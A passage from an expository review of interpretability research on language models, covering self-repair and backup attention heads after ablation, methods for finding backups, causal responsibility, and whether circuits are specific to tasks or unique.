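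They were only moderately worried that repair by other components would affect circuit discovery. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely hides the most important ones. It can still put borderline components on the wrong side of a threshold, and on narrow tasks the repair may be complete.

### Backups and counterweights

Work from 2026 separates these mechanisms more precisely. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the right name on the IOI task and divided the response into three parts:

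loss in margin = removed contribution − released suppression − backup response − rescaling

Released suppression comes from heads like the negative name movers, which have less to suppress when the name has less support. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 points of repair. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 points, the backup response for 0.51, and rescaling for the remaining 0.14 or so.

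They then compared six Pythia models of different sizes after removing heads that contributed a total of 0.5 points of margin in each. The table shows the smallest and largest models.

| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Change in margin after the removal | about +0.05 | about −0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Share of the removed contribution offset by released suppression | about 73% | just over 10% |
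| Share of the rest offset by other heads | about 80% | about 9% |

The last row comes from a separate experiment that removed about 0.8 points. In the smallest model, the retrieval heads would seem to do nothing, since removing them slightly improves the margin. In the largest model, the same amount of damage has a clearly visible effect. At least on this task, a small ablation effect is therefore weaker evidence that a component does nothing in a small model than in a large one, and much of the research on circuits uses small models. The OPT models showed a similar trend.

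Other components also compensate for damage milder than removal. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smallest model at very low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 points, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ask whether compensating components switch on after a removal or respond to the removed signal all the time. A full removal can't answer this because it tests only one level of the signal, so they changed the level gradually. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the margin between the two verdicts. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on the given statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value.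 They found that the contribution of a later neuron or direction followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The signal level λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the main neurons carry no information about truth, and −1 when they carry the opposite verdict. "Own" is what the later component contributes at λ = 0, and γ is a fixed slope. For example, a component with an own contribution of 1 and a slope of −3 opposes the verdict by 2 in the intact model and supports it by 1 when the signal is gone.

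Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the contributions at two levels in between fairly well. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked in the four larger models.

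Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is a counterweight that also operates normally, and that a removal only reveals it. They have good evidence that the response is gradual within the normal range of signals, though the response levels off outside that range. But a negative slope could come from a component that opposes the answer less or from one that supports it more. The second kind is still a backup, even if it responds gradually. They also selected directions that promote or suppress words about truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components.

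### Removing the main components first

Conditional co-ablation is a 2026 method for finding backup components by first removing the components already known to matter. Its developers tested it mainly on the IOI circuit, using prompts on which GPT-2 small had an average margin of 2.57. They set the outputs of attention heads to zero, separately and together.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate costs | Cost when removed together |
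|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined. If we treat the two groups like a and b, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Removing the backups does 0.30 of damage in the intact model and 1.02 after the name movers are removed.

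The heads' direct contributions changed much more than the margin did. Removing the name movers took their contribution from 2.52 to zero. The contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, rose from −0.77 to 0.39. Slightly more than half of the heads' compensation therefore came from heads that Wang and colleagues had not labelled as backups.

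To score a candidate head, the researchers measure how much removing it changes the logits in the intact model, then how much removing it changes them after the name movers are gone. The score is the growth in the size of this effect:

score = size of effect after the first removal − size of effect in the intact model

The size of each effect is Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Changes to likely tokens therefore count more, and a change that is the same for every token adds nothing to the size. The method needs about two runs of the model per candidate on each prompt and no gradients.

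One of two mathematical results supporting the score shows that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Suppose the output is q + (1 − q)b, where b is the backup's activation and q is 1 while the main components are present and 0 once they are removed. Another component, with activation n, never affects the output. Let b and n both equal 1. While q is 1, removing either component changes nothing and the gradient with respect to each is zero, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish them. When q falls to 0, the output equals b, so removing the backup lowers the output by 1, while removing the other component still changes nothing.

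The second result is that the growth in a candidate's effect exactly equals the sum of all the interactions between the candidate and the removed components. With one removed component there is a single interaction, such as the 2 in the max example. With three there are seven, because the candidate can interact with each component, each pair and all three together. Comparing the candidate's effect before and after the first removal gives the total without measuring each interaction, but it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

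The researchers then tested whether the score ranks the eight known backups above other heads. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, where 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. Scoring each head by the effect of removing it from the intact model gave 0.603, and the best gradient score for the intact model gave 0.665. The paper's abstract gives 0.815 for the best intact-model score, but its results tables give 0.665. Using only the effect after the first removal gave 0.758, lower than conditional co-ablation because heads that always matter also score highly. Conditional co-ablation still placed only four of the eight backups among the top eight heads, and six in the top twenty.

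The ranking depends on removing the name movers first. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, effect on the output and depth in the model. When they removed these sets instead, the average AUC was about 0.40. Holding the rescaling factors at their values from the intact model raised the AUC for the name movers to 0.983, and the known backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling doesn't produce the result.

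This test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups partly by what they did after the name movers were removed. The researchers therefore chose a second set of likely backups using only where heads attend, whether they copy names, and how little they contribute in the intact model. On this set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single removals 0.444.

But a researcher can also find these backups in GPT-2 small by studying the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers identified the backups with an AUC of 0.93. This doesn't contradict the first mathematical result, which concerns measurements of one component at a time.

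The backups are also not completely dormant. When the researchers turned the name movers down in steps of 25%, the average damage from removing one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are almost equal, which agrees with the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found. The function max(a, b) is misleading here because b has no effect until a falls below 2.

To check whether the backups cause the repair, the researchers removed the name movers and held other heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. Holding the eight known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and holding the method's top eight lowered it by 0.90. This is good evidence that these heads' responses to the removal matter. However, holding heads chosen for firing together with the name movers lowered it by 1.97, so the size of the loss doesn't show which heads are the backups.

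The researchers also added the method's top eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. They compared how much removing the name movers harmed the circuit with how much it harmed the full model. Adding the eight heads reduced the difference from 0.47 to 0.24 in the results tables, though the abstract gives 0.75 and 0.21. With random heads instead, it was 0.50. In another test, they removed the name movers together with the method's top eight heads and compared the resulting margins with those from removing the name movers and the known backups. The margins differed by 0.99 on average, only a little better than the 1.24 for random heads.

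Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. The researchers compared the scores with the repair each head carried, which they measured by holding the head at its intact output. They did this for four groups of heads, with three kinds of prompt for each. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. They also tested eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, removing four induction heads from each and then ten more heads chosen by the method. Removing these ten did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing ten random heads, depending on the model. But removing heads chosen by a gradient score from the intact model did about as much damage on average. The test therefore shows that the method finds important heads in other models, but not that they are backups.

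### Which part is responsible

In the max example, a produces the output, and b would produce most of it if a were missing. McGrath and colleagues ask which should count as responsible in such a case, the part that has the effect in the intact model or the parts that compensate after an ablation.

Philosophers call this situation preemption. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011), a paper on software for analysing causal examples, gives the example of a general, a major and a private. The private acts because of the general's order, but would have done the same on the major's order if the general had given none. If we ask only what would have happened without the general's order, we miss the actual cause.

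In overdetermination, a related case, several causes are each sufficient for the effect. For example, two heads might both write the right name when either would be enough. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains that the term usually refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and argues that both kinds of redundancy affect any method that intervenes on a system with many simultaneous causes. The backups in GPT-2 small don't fit either category neatly, since they contribute 0.57 in the intact model and much more after the name movers are removed.

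McGrath and colleagues suggest using computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality. In one version of the theory, we may test a suspected cause by removing it while keeping other parts of the system as they actually were. If we keep the backup's contribution at 0 and remove a, the output falls from 3 to 0, so a is a cause. Removing b leaves the output at 3 whatever else we keep fixed, so b is not a cause.

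For a, this is the same calculation as the direct effect. But the direct effect would miss a component that works through others, such as an S-inhibition head, which changes where the name movers attend. To test such a head, a researcher can hold only the suspected backups at their intact outputs and let the other components respond.

This identifies what produced the output on a given input, which is what someone explaining the model's behaviour needs to know. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour also has to find b, and any other component that would take over once a and b were removed. The claim that the function is in a is therefore true if it means that a produced the output, but false if it means that removing a would disable the behaviour.

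### AND and OR gates

The same distinction affects which components belong in a circuit. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three ways in which several components can feed into another:

- **AND gate:** the receiving component works only if all the inputs are present.
- **OR gate:** any one input is enough.
- **ADDER gate:** each input adds its own share.

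Noising misses OR gates, such as the two heads that supply a noun's number, and denoising misses AND gates. Both find ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues therefore extract one circuit with each method and compare them. They assign an edge to an AND gate if it appears only in the noising circuit, to an OR gate if only in the denoising circuit, and to an ADDER gate if in both.

They checked these labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. They also found that OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect paths for different functions that are all needed.

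The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour includes every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest set of edges whose removal destroys the behaviour includes every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate. A search for the smallest circuit that still works will therefore leave out backups, and deleting that circuit may not remove the behaviour. In the max example, *a* alone reproduces the full output, but removing *a* still leaves two thirds of it. Other circuits may also do the same work in parallel in the intact model.

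The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, it will contain ADDER edges that the other lacks, and the comparison will mislabel them as AND edges. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits about the same number of edges.

Real components may also fall between the three types. Removing the name movers alone lowers performance by 0.28, removing their backups alone lowers it by 0.30, and removing both lowers it by 1.30. If the two groups formed an ADDER gate, removing both would lower performance by only 0.58, the sum of the separate drops. If they formed an OR gate, removing either group alone would barely lower it. The three measured drops describe the relationship better than either label.

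## Whether the component serves one function or many

If every task needs a component, showing that a particular task needs it reveals nothing about how the model performs that task. A computer can't add two numbers without its power supply, but the power supply doesn't do the adding. To distinguish components specific to one task from those every task needs, researchers have to remove the circuits for several tasks in turn and measure the model's performance on all the tasks each time.

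### Comparing removals across tasks

Suppose a model is 95% accurate on both addition problems and indirect object identification (IOI) sentences. The table gives invented figures for the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after three removals.

| Removed | Drop on addition | Drop on IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Addition circuit | 60 | 55 |
| IOI circuit | 57 | 58 |
| Random set of the same size and type | 10 | 12 |

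Removing either circuit harms that circuit's task far more than removing the random set does, so both circuits look necessary. But removing the IOI circuit harms addition almost as much as removing the addition circuit does, so neither circuit is specific. The random set has to match the circuit's size and its mix of attention heads and MLP blocks, because an MLP block is much larger than a head and removing one usually does more harm.

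Testing one circuit on two tasks isn't enough to show that it is specific to one of them. If removing the addition circuit lowered the addition score by 60 points and the IOI score by 20, addition might simply be easier to disrupt. Neuropsychologists have the same problem with brain injuries. After surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could still repeat a short list of digits but could no longer form lasting memories. Lasting memories might simply be more fragile. But another patient, K.F., formed lasting memories normally and could repeat only one or two digits. A pair of cases like this is called a double dissociation, and it rules out the explanation that one ability is easier to damage. The equivalent in a model is a pair of circuits where removing either one harms its own task much more than the other's.

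Even a double dissociation can suggest the wrong function for a component. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nearly half of the removals made no difference, nearly half stopped all three games, and the rest stopped only one or two. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two form a double dissociation, but neither transistor is dedicated to a particular game. The transistors make up general parts such as adders, and each game depends on some of these parts while it starts. A specificity test therefore shows which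 of the tested tasks depend on a part, but the part's actual function may not be one of those tasks.

### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani ran this kind of test on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic (evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)"), IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions.

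For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored the model's components with EAP-IG and with RelP, and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They measured its consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers. Then they set the task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Their necessity score includes a random control, drawn from outside the circuit:

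necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model gets 90% right, removing the control set reduces this to 80% and removing the circuit reduces it to 20%, the necessity is (80 − 20) ÷ 90, or 0.67. To measure specificity, they compared removals on the same task:

specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing another task's circuit

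| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Neither circuits made of heads and MLP blocks nor circuits made of neurons were both consistent and specific. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern, with EAP-IG gaps of 1.6 points for heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 points for neurons.

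Learned features didn't resolve the conflict. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features had about a tenth as many units as circuits of neurons, but they were about as specific and only somewhat more consistent.

Some tasks departed from the pattern. When Li and Subramani divided each pair of circuits of heads and MLP blocks into shared and exclusive parts, removing the shared part usually did the most damage, except on addition. Removing the components exclusive to the addition circuit destroyed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Removing the Boolean logic circuit reduced accuracy on that task only slightly, whichever unit the circuit was made of, but some of the models were not far above chance on it, so they had little accuracy to lose.

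The neuron circuit for IOI was the opposite exception, because removing it left accuracy on IOI unchanged. The feature circuit in Gemma 2 2B helps explain why. Removing the 256 features that most examples shared also left accuracy unchanged, at 100%. But removing each example's highest-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Averaging over many examples can therefore pick out what the prompts have in common and miss the computation the researcher wants to find.

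Consistency can also be high before a model has learned a task. Li and Subramani tracked OLMo 2 1B through its training, using a stricter threshold that required a component to appear in the circuits for 95% of the examples. Consistency was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67%, when the model was near chance on most of the tasks. It was 26% or lower for most of the remaining training. High consistency is therefore not evidence that the model has a stable method for the task.

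### How much of the overlap comes from the MLP blocks

The circuits depended heavily on the attribution method. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. For neurons, changing the task altered the circuit more. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.16, while circuits for different tasks had almost none, apart from those for the two closely related ARC tasks.

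Much of this comes from how EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of its components contains about 23. Nearly all of the components EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks, whatever the task. In the Gemma 2 models, the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. A method that always selects most of the MLP blocks will produce circuits that are consistent across examples but not specific to a task.

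This also weakens the random control. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so none remain for a control set that is supposed to contain just as many. Removing this circuit leaves only attention heads, which probably couldn't do any of the six tasks. The small gap for EAP-IG is good evidence that these circuits don't isolate a task, but much weaker evidence that no set of heads and MLP blocks could. The smallest circuits that Li and Subramani tested, with 1% of the components, were specific for addition in most models.

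RelP selects fewer MLP blocks. Its specificity gap averaged about 13 points in the two Gemma models but close to zero in the other three. Its circuits also had low necessity. If removing a circuit does little more harm than removing a random set, one can't expect it to do much more harm than removing another task's circuit.

Li and Subramani found that all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama 3.2 3B share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. They analysed only the heads. One sends 76% of its attention from the last position to the marker at the start of the text. Heads that do this are called attention sinks. Another sends 74% to the body of the prompt, especially to the digits in addition problems and the names in IOI sentences. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt. These patterns suggest general roles, but they show only where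 the heads attend, not what they contribute.

The specificity gap for neurons also needs checking because it doesn't account for differences in circuit size. With EAP-IG in Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the colour questions has nearly 7,000 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits average about 1,200. Removing the colour circuit may harm the colour task more than removing the others does partly because it is larger. But size can't explain the result for ARC Challenge, whose circuit has only about 170 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits average about 2,600. Removing the ARC Challenge circuit reduced accuracy on that task by more than half, compared with an average of about 30% for removing the others. This is strong evidence that some groups of neurons matter much more for one kind of task than for others.

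### Evidence for specialised neurons

Research on larger models supports specialisation. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =".

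One study used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron and selected the top 0.1% for each task. The average overlap in selected neurons was 12.9% between two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels, largely reproduced the four domains.

They then replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from the other prompt in each pair and measured accuracy on every task except the one used to select the neurons.

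| Domain of the selected neurons | Tasks in the domain | Drop on other tasks in the domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The averages were 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 across domains. The first average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain task pairs. It would fall to about 19 if each domain had equal weight. Many of the formal tasks are also closely related, such as the same sums written in digits and in words. The case for a separate social domain is weakest, because the difference between its own tasks and others was not statistically significant.

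Language and the other domains show a clear double dissociation. Replacing the language neurons hardly affected reasoning, and replacing the other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set its language neurons to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. It wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when they zeroed its physical reasoning neurons instead. This is only one question, and they zeroed 5% of the neurons instead of 0.1% to get a visible effect.

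Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to words about people or materials rather than to a kind of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by prompt similarity. With the best of four similarity measures, the groups matched the domains with a score of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 for the neurons. They also repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and the rest but no clear divisions among the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the prompts alone don't produce the four groups, although GPT-2 small differs from the larger models in much more than its ability to reason.

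The size of the effects depends on the replacement values. Values from the other prompt do the most harm because they also favour the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within formal reasoning was 32.9 points with these values, 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. With all three methods, replacing the neurons' values harmed performance more in their own domain than in others. But the smaller drops with averages and zeros show that the model can do most of these tasks without the selected neurons, so the evidence that the neurons are specific to a domain is stronger than the evidence that they are necessary.

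*Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) compares circuits for formal linguistic tasks, such as agreement, with circuits for functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts. The formal and functional circuits overlapped little, which fits the idea of separate mechanisms. But circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little with one another, so there was no sign of a single language network like the one in the human brain. A separation between formal and functional tasks did appear when the researchers tested how well one task's circuit could perform another task. Circuits with few parts in common may therefore still perform similar functions, so overlap alone is a poor measure of shared function.

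### Methods borrowed from brain research

Neuroscientists often find specialised brain regions with a functional localiser, a pair of conditions that differ mainly in whether they require the ability being studied. To find regions involved in theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's mental states, they compare brain activity during two kinds of story. In one, a person has a false belief, for example about where his keys are. In the other, an object such as an old bus timetable contains false information. A region that responds more to the first kind is a candidate for involvement in theory of mind.

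AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied a localiser to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They found units that respond selectively to language, and removing those units impaired language tasks. Their results for reasoning were mixed. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used a much larger set of stories to look for theory of mind in 20 models. They set to zero up to 1% of the units in the layers' outputs, choosing those whose activations differed most between the two kinds of story. For comparison, they set to zero the same number of units with the smallest differences.

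The study tested whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Removing the selected units reduced performance on both. In the study's statistical model, the effect on theory of mind was 0.25 relative to the intact model but only 0.06 relative to removing units that barely responded to the difference between the stories. This suggests that removing those comparison units would have caused about three quarters of the damage. The figures for pragmatics were similar, at 0.30 and 0.07.

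The evidence for specificity was even weaker. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no reliable drop on two tests of general language ability, but couldn't show that performance dropped more on pragmatics than on those tests. Removing the selected units often harmed the models' ability to track objects in a story about as much as their theory of mind, so the units may support a more general skill that both tasks require. Removal tests matter even more for a localiser than for an attribution score, because a localiser selects units whose activations vary with a condition.

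In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a 13-billion-parameter model that processes images and text. They gave the damaged model the same picture-naming and sentence-completion tests that stroke patients had taken. Using data from about 200 patients for each test, they trained a statistical model to predict the location of a patient's brain damage from the types of error they made. They then applied this statistical model to the language model's errors.

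Each predicted lesion was compared with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. The match was better than the average match with five random patients in 67.1% of cases for picture naming and 68.3% for sentence completion. The average improvement in correlation was small, at 0.013 for picture naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

This comparison doesn't test whether a layer has a specific function. The predicted lesion and the choice of patients both depend on the same error profile, and the statistical model was fitted to data from the same group of patients. A plausible made-up error profile might pass just as well. The evidence for specific functions is that damage to different layers produced different errors, with errors of meaning most common after damage to layers 8 to 20. But the type of error also changed with the amount of damage: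 moderate noise mostly produced errors of meaning and unrelated words, while severe noise often produced no answer at all. If some layers are more sensitive to noise, the same amount could produce different errors in different layers even if none of them is specialised.

### Why the answers differ

The two largest studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that neuron circuits were specific. Han and colleagues examined only neurons, while Li and Subramani's negative result concerns whole attention heads and MLP blocks. An MLP block in one of Han and colleagues' models contains around 30,000 neurons. If some of these matter for arithmetic and others for grammar, removing the whole block will harm both. Han and colleagues did find that neurons from all the reasoning domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

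The result also depends on how many neurons are selected. When Han and colleagues increased the selection from 0.1% to 5% of the neurons, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across domains fell from 4.3 to 1.4. In Li and Subramani's models, the EAP-IG specificity gap for neurons fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they kept the top 30% for each example instead of the top 10%. The neurons with the highest scores seem to be the most specialised, so a stricter threshold favours a finding of modularity over one of overlap.

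The two studies' results may also differ because they scored different token positions. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, while Li and Subramani summed scores across the whole prompt. Processing the prompt probably requires many of the same steps in every task, and scoring only the last token leaves out most of them.

Specificity also means something different in each study. Han and colleagues tested whether neurons selected for one task also matter for other tasks in the same domain, so a neuron that matters for every kind of arithmetic counts there as evidence of specialisation. If Li and Subramani had used six arithmetic tasks, the same neuron would have counted as evidence against specialisation. A claim that a component is specific therefore has to name the tasks it is not needed for, and those should include closely related tasks as well as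 distant ones.

The result also depends on whether neurons are set to zero or have their values swapped between prompts. Setting Yavuz's capital-city neurons to zero did harm, but swapping their values between questions did not, because those values were nearly constant. If every task needs neurons like these, swapping values between paired prompts will miss them and make the model look more modular than it is. This doesn't explain away the result in Qwen2.5-32B, where setting the selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy in other domains by less than 1.5 points. But attribution patching wouldn't have selected a constant neuron, so the experiment can't show how much of the model consists of such shared parts.

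No one has yet run both analyses on the same models. The larger models may be more specialised because they have more room for separate mechanisms, as Li and Subramani suggest.

### Reuse as a way to generalise

Li and Subramani also consider the reply that overlap is not a fault in the attribution. Training may favour parts that a model can use for many purposes, as programmers write a function once and call it from many places. A model that had to learn separately how to copy a name, a colour and a number would need more examples and would do worse on new tasks. In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found some evidence for this kind of reuse in GPT-2 Medium, whose circuits for IOI and for a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their heads. Both tasks require the model to pick the right item from the prompt and copy it.

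The reply is right that a head contributing to both tasks should score high on each, but the description of the head has to change. "This head identifies the indirect object" is wrong if the head also picks out colours, while "this head copies a selected item from the prompt" may be right. The same correction applies to the transistors in the microprocessor, which belong to an adder rather than to a game.

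Overlap alone doesn't show that two tasks use the same method. They may share a component because both require copying, or because the model can't process any text without it. Li and Subramani found that the circuits for addition and for science questions overlap, although these tasks have no obvious method in common.

A claim about a general function needs its own specificity test, with tasks chosen to match the function. If a head copies items from the prompt, removing it should harm tasks that require copying, whatever their subject, but have little effect on tasks about the same subjects that don't require copying. The head in Llama 3.2 3B that attends to digits in sums and names in IOI sentences would be a good candidate for this test. All six of Li and Subramani's tasks rely on information in the prompt, so their results can't show whether the head is specific to retrieving that information.

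## Whether a different circuit would do as well

A circuit can be necessary for a task and specific to it without being the only circuit that could perform it. To test whether it is the only one, researchers run the circuit alone to see whether it is sufficient, then look for another sufficient circuit that shares few edges with it.

### Running a circuit alone

In a sufficiency test, the researcher lets each edge in the circuit carry its usual value and overwrites every other edge with zero or with the value from a corrupted input. The model's weights stay the same, but most components receive only part of their usual input.

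The result depends heavily on whether the test keeps single edges or whole components. An edge connects a component's output to one later input. Attention heads have separate query, key and value inputs, so a component has three edges to each head in a later layer. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only one of them, an edge-level test keeps that one, while a component-level test keeps all 409.

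A circuit with a single outgoing edge from each component would contain about 0.5% of GPT-2 small's edges. A component-level test of this circuit would run the whole model and give a perfect score, whichever edges the method chose. Real circuits can come close to this. One of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuits discussed below has 4% of the model's edges but touches 73% of its components. This is why component-level tests gave such inflated scores in the experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues.

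### Every explanation of a small network

Nobody can test every possible circuit in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for such a test. The networks computed Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers listed the circuits in one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and found many different perfect circuits, meaning circuits that gave the same answer as the full network on every input.

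Suppose that three neurons are each 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no, and the network answers yes if their sum is greater than 0.5. Any one of these neurons is enough to give the right answer, and so is any pair or all three, so the network contains seven perfect circuits. In the intact network, all three neurons contribute to every yes, for a sum of 3. But a sum of 1 is enough, so a sufficiency test can't single out any of the seven circuits.

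Knowing the circuit didn't settle what it computes either. For each perfect circuit, Méloux and colleagues found several valid ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. They also proposed algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking whether the first is true without the second or the second without the first. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms for XOR, and both matched the network perfectly, each in several places. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the number of valid explanations in these experiments grew dramatically with network size.

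Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique. A single working explanation may be enough to predict or change a model's behaviour, but certification requires ruling out every alternative.

### Two circuits for the same sentences

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. (This is not the group that classified AND and OR gates.) They trained a mask over the model's edges, with zeros in place of everything outside the circuit. The training objective rewards right answers, penalises size, and rewards completeness, which means that the rest of the model should fail at the task once the circuit is gone. After finding a first circuit, they added a penalty for reusing its edges:

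overlap penalty = sum of the probabilities of keeping each edge of the first circuit ÷ number of edges in the model

On IOI, the search produced two circuits, A and B. Accuracy is the share of sentences where the model gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated name, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.6% | 4.0% |
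| Share of the model's components | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, or 1.9%. Chen and colleagues found pairs of circuits with overlaps between 5.3% and 11.0% on six grammar tasks and a Python code task, and every circuit was more than 91% accurate.

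These figures measure shared connections. When Chen and colleagues counted shared components instead, A and B overlapped by 64.2%. Much of that overlap would be expected by chance, since random selections of about two thirds to three quarters of the components would overlap by 54%. Still, the result is a stronger objection to claims about which connections perform a task than to claims about which heads do.

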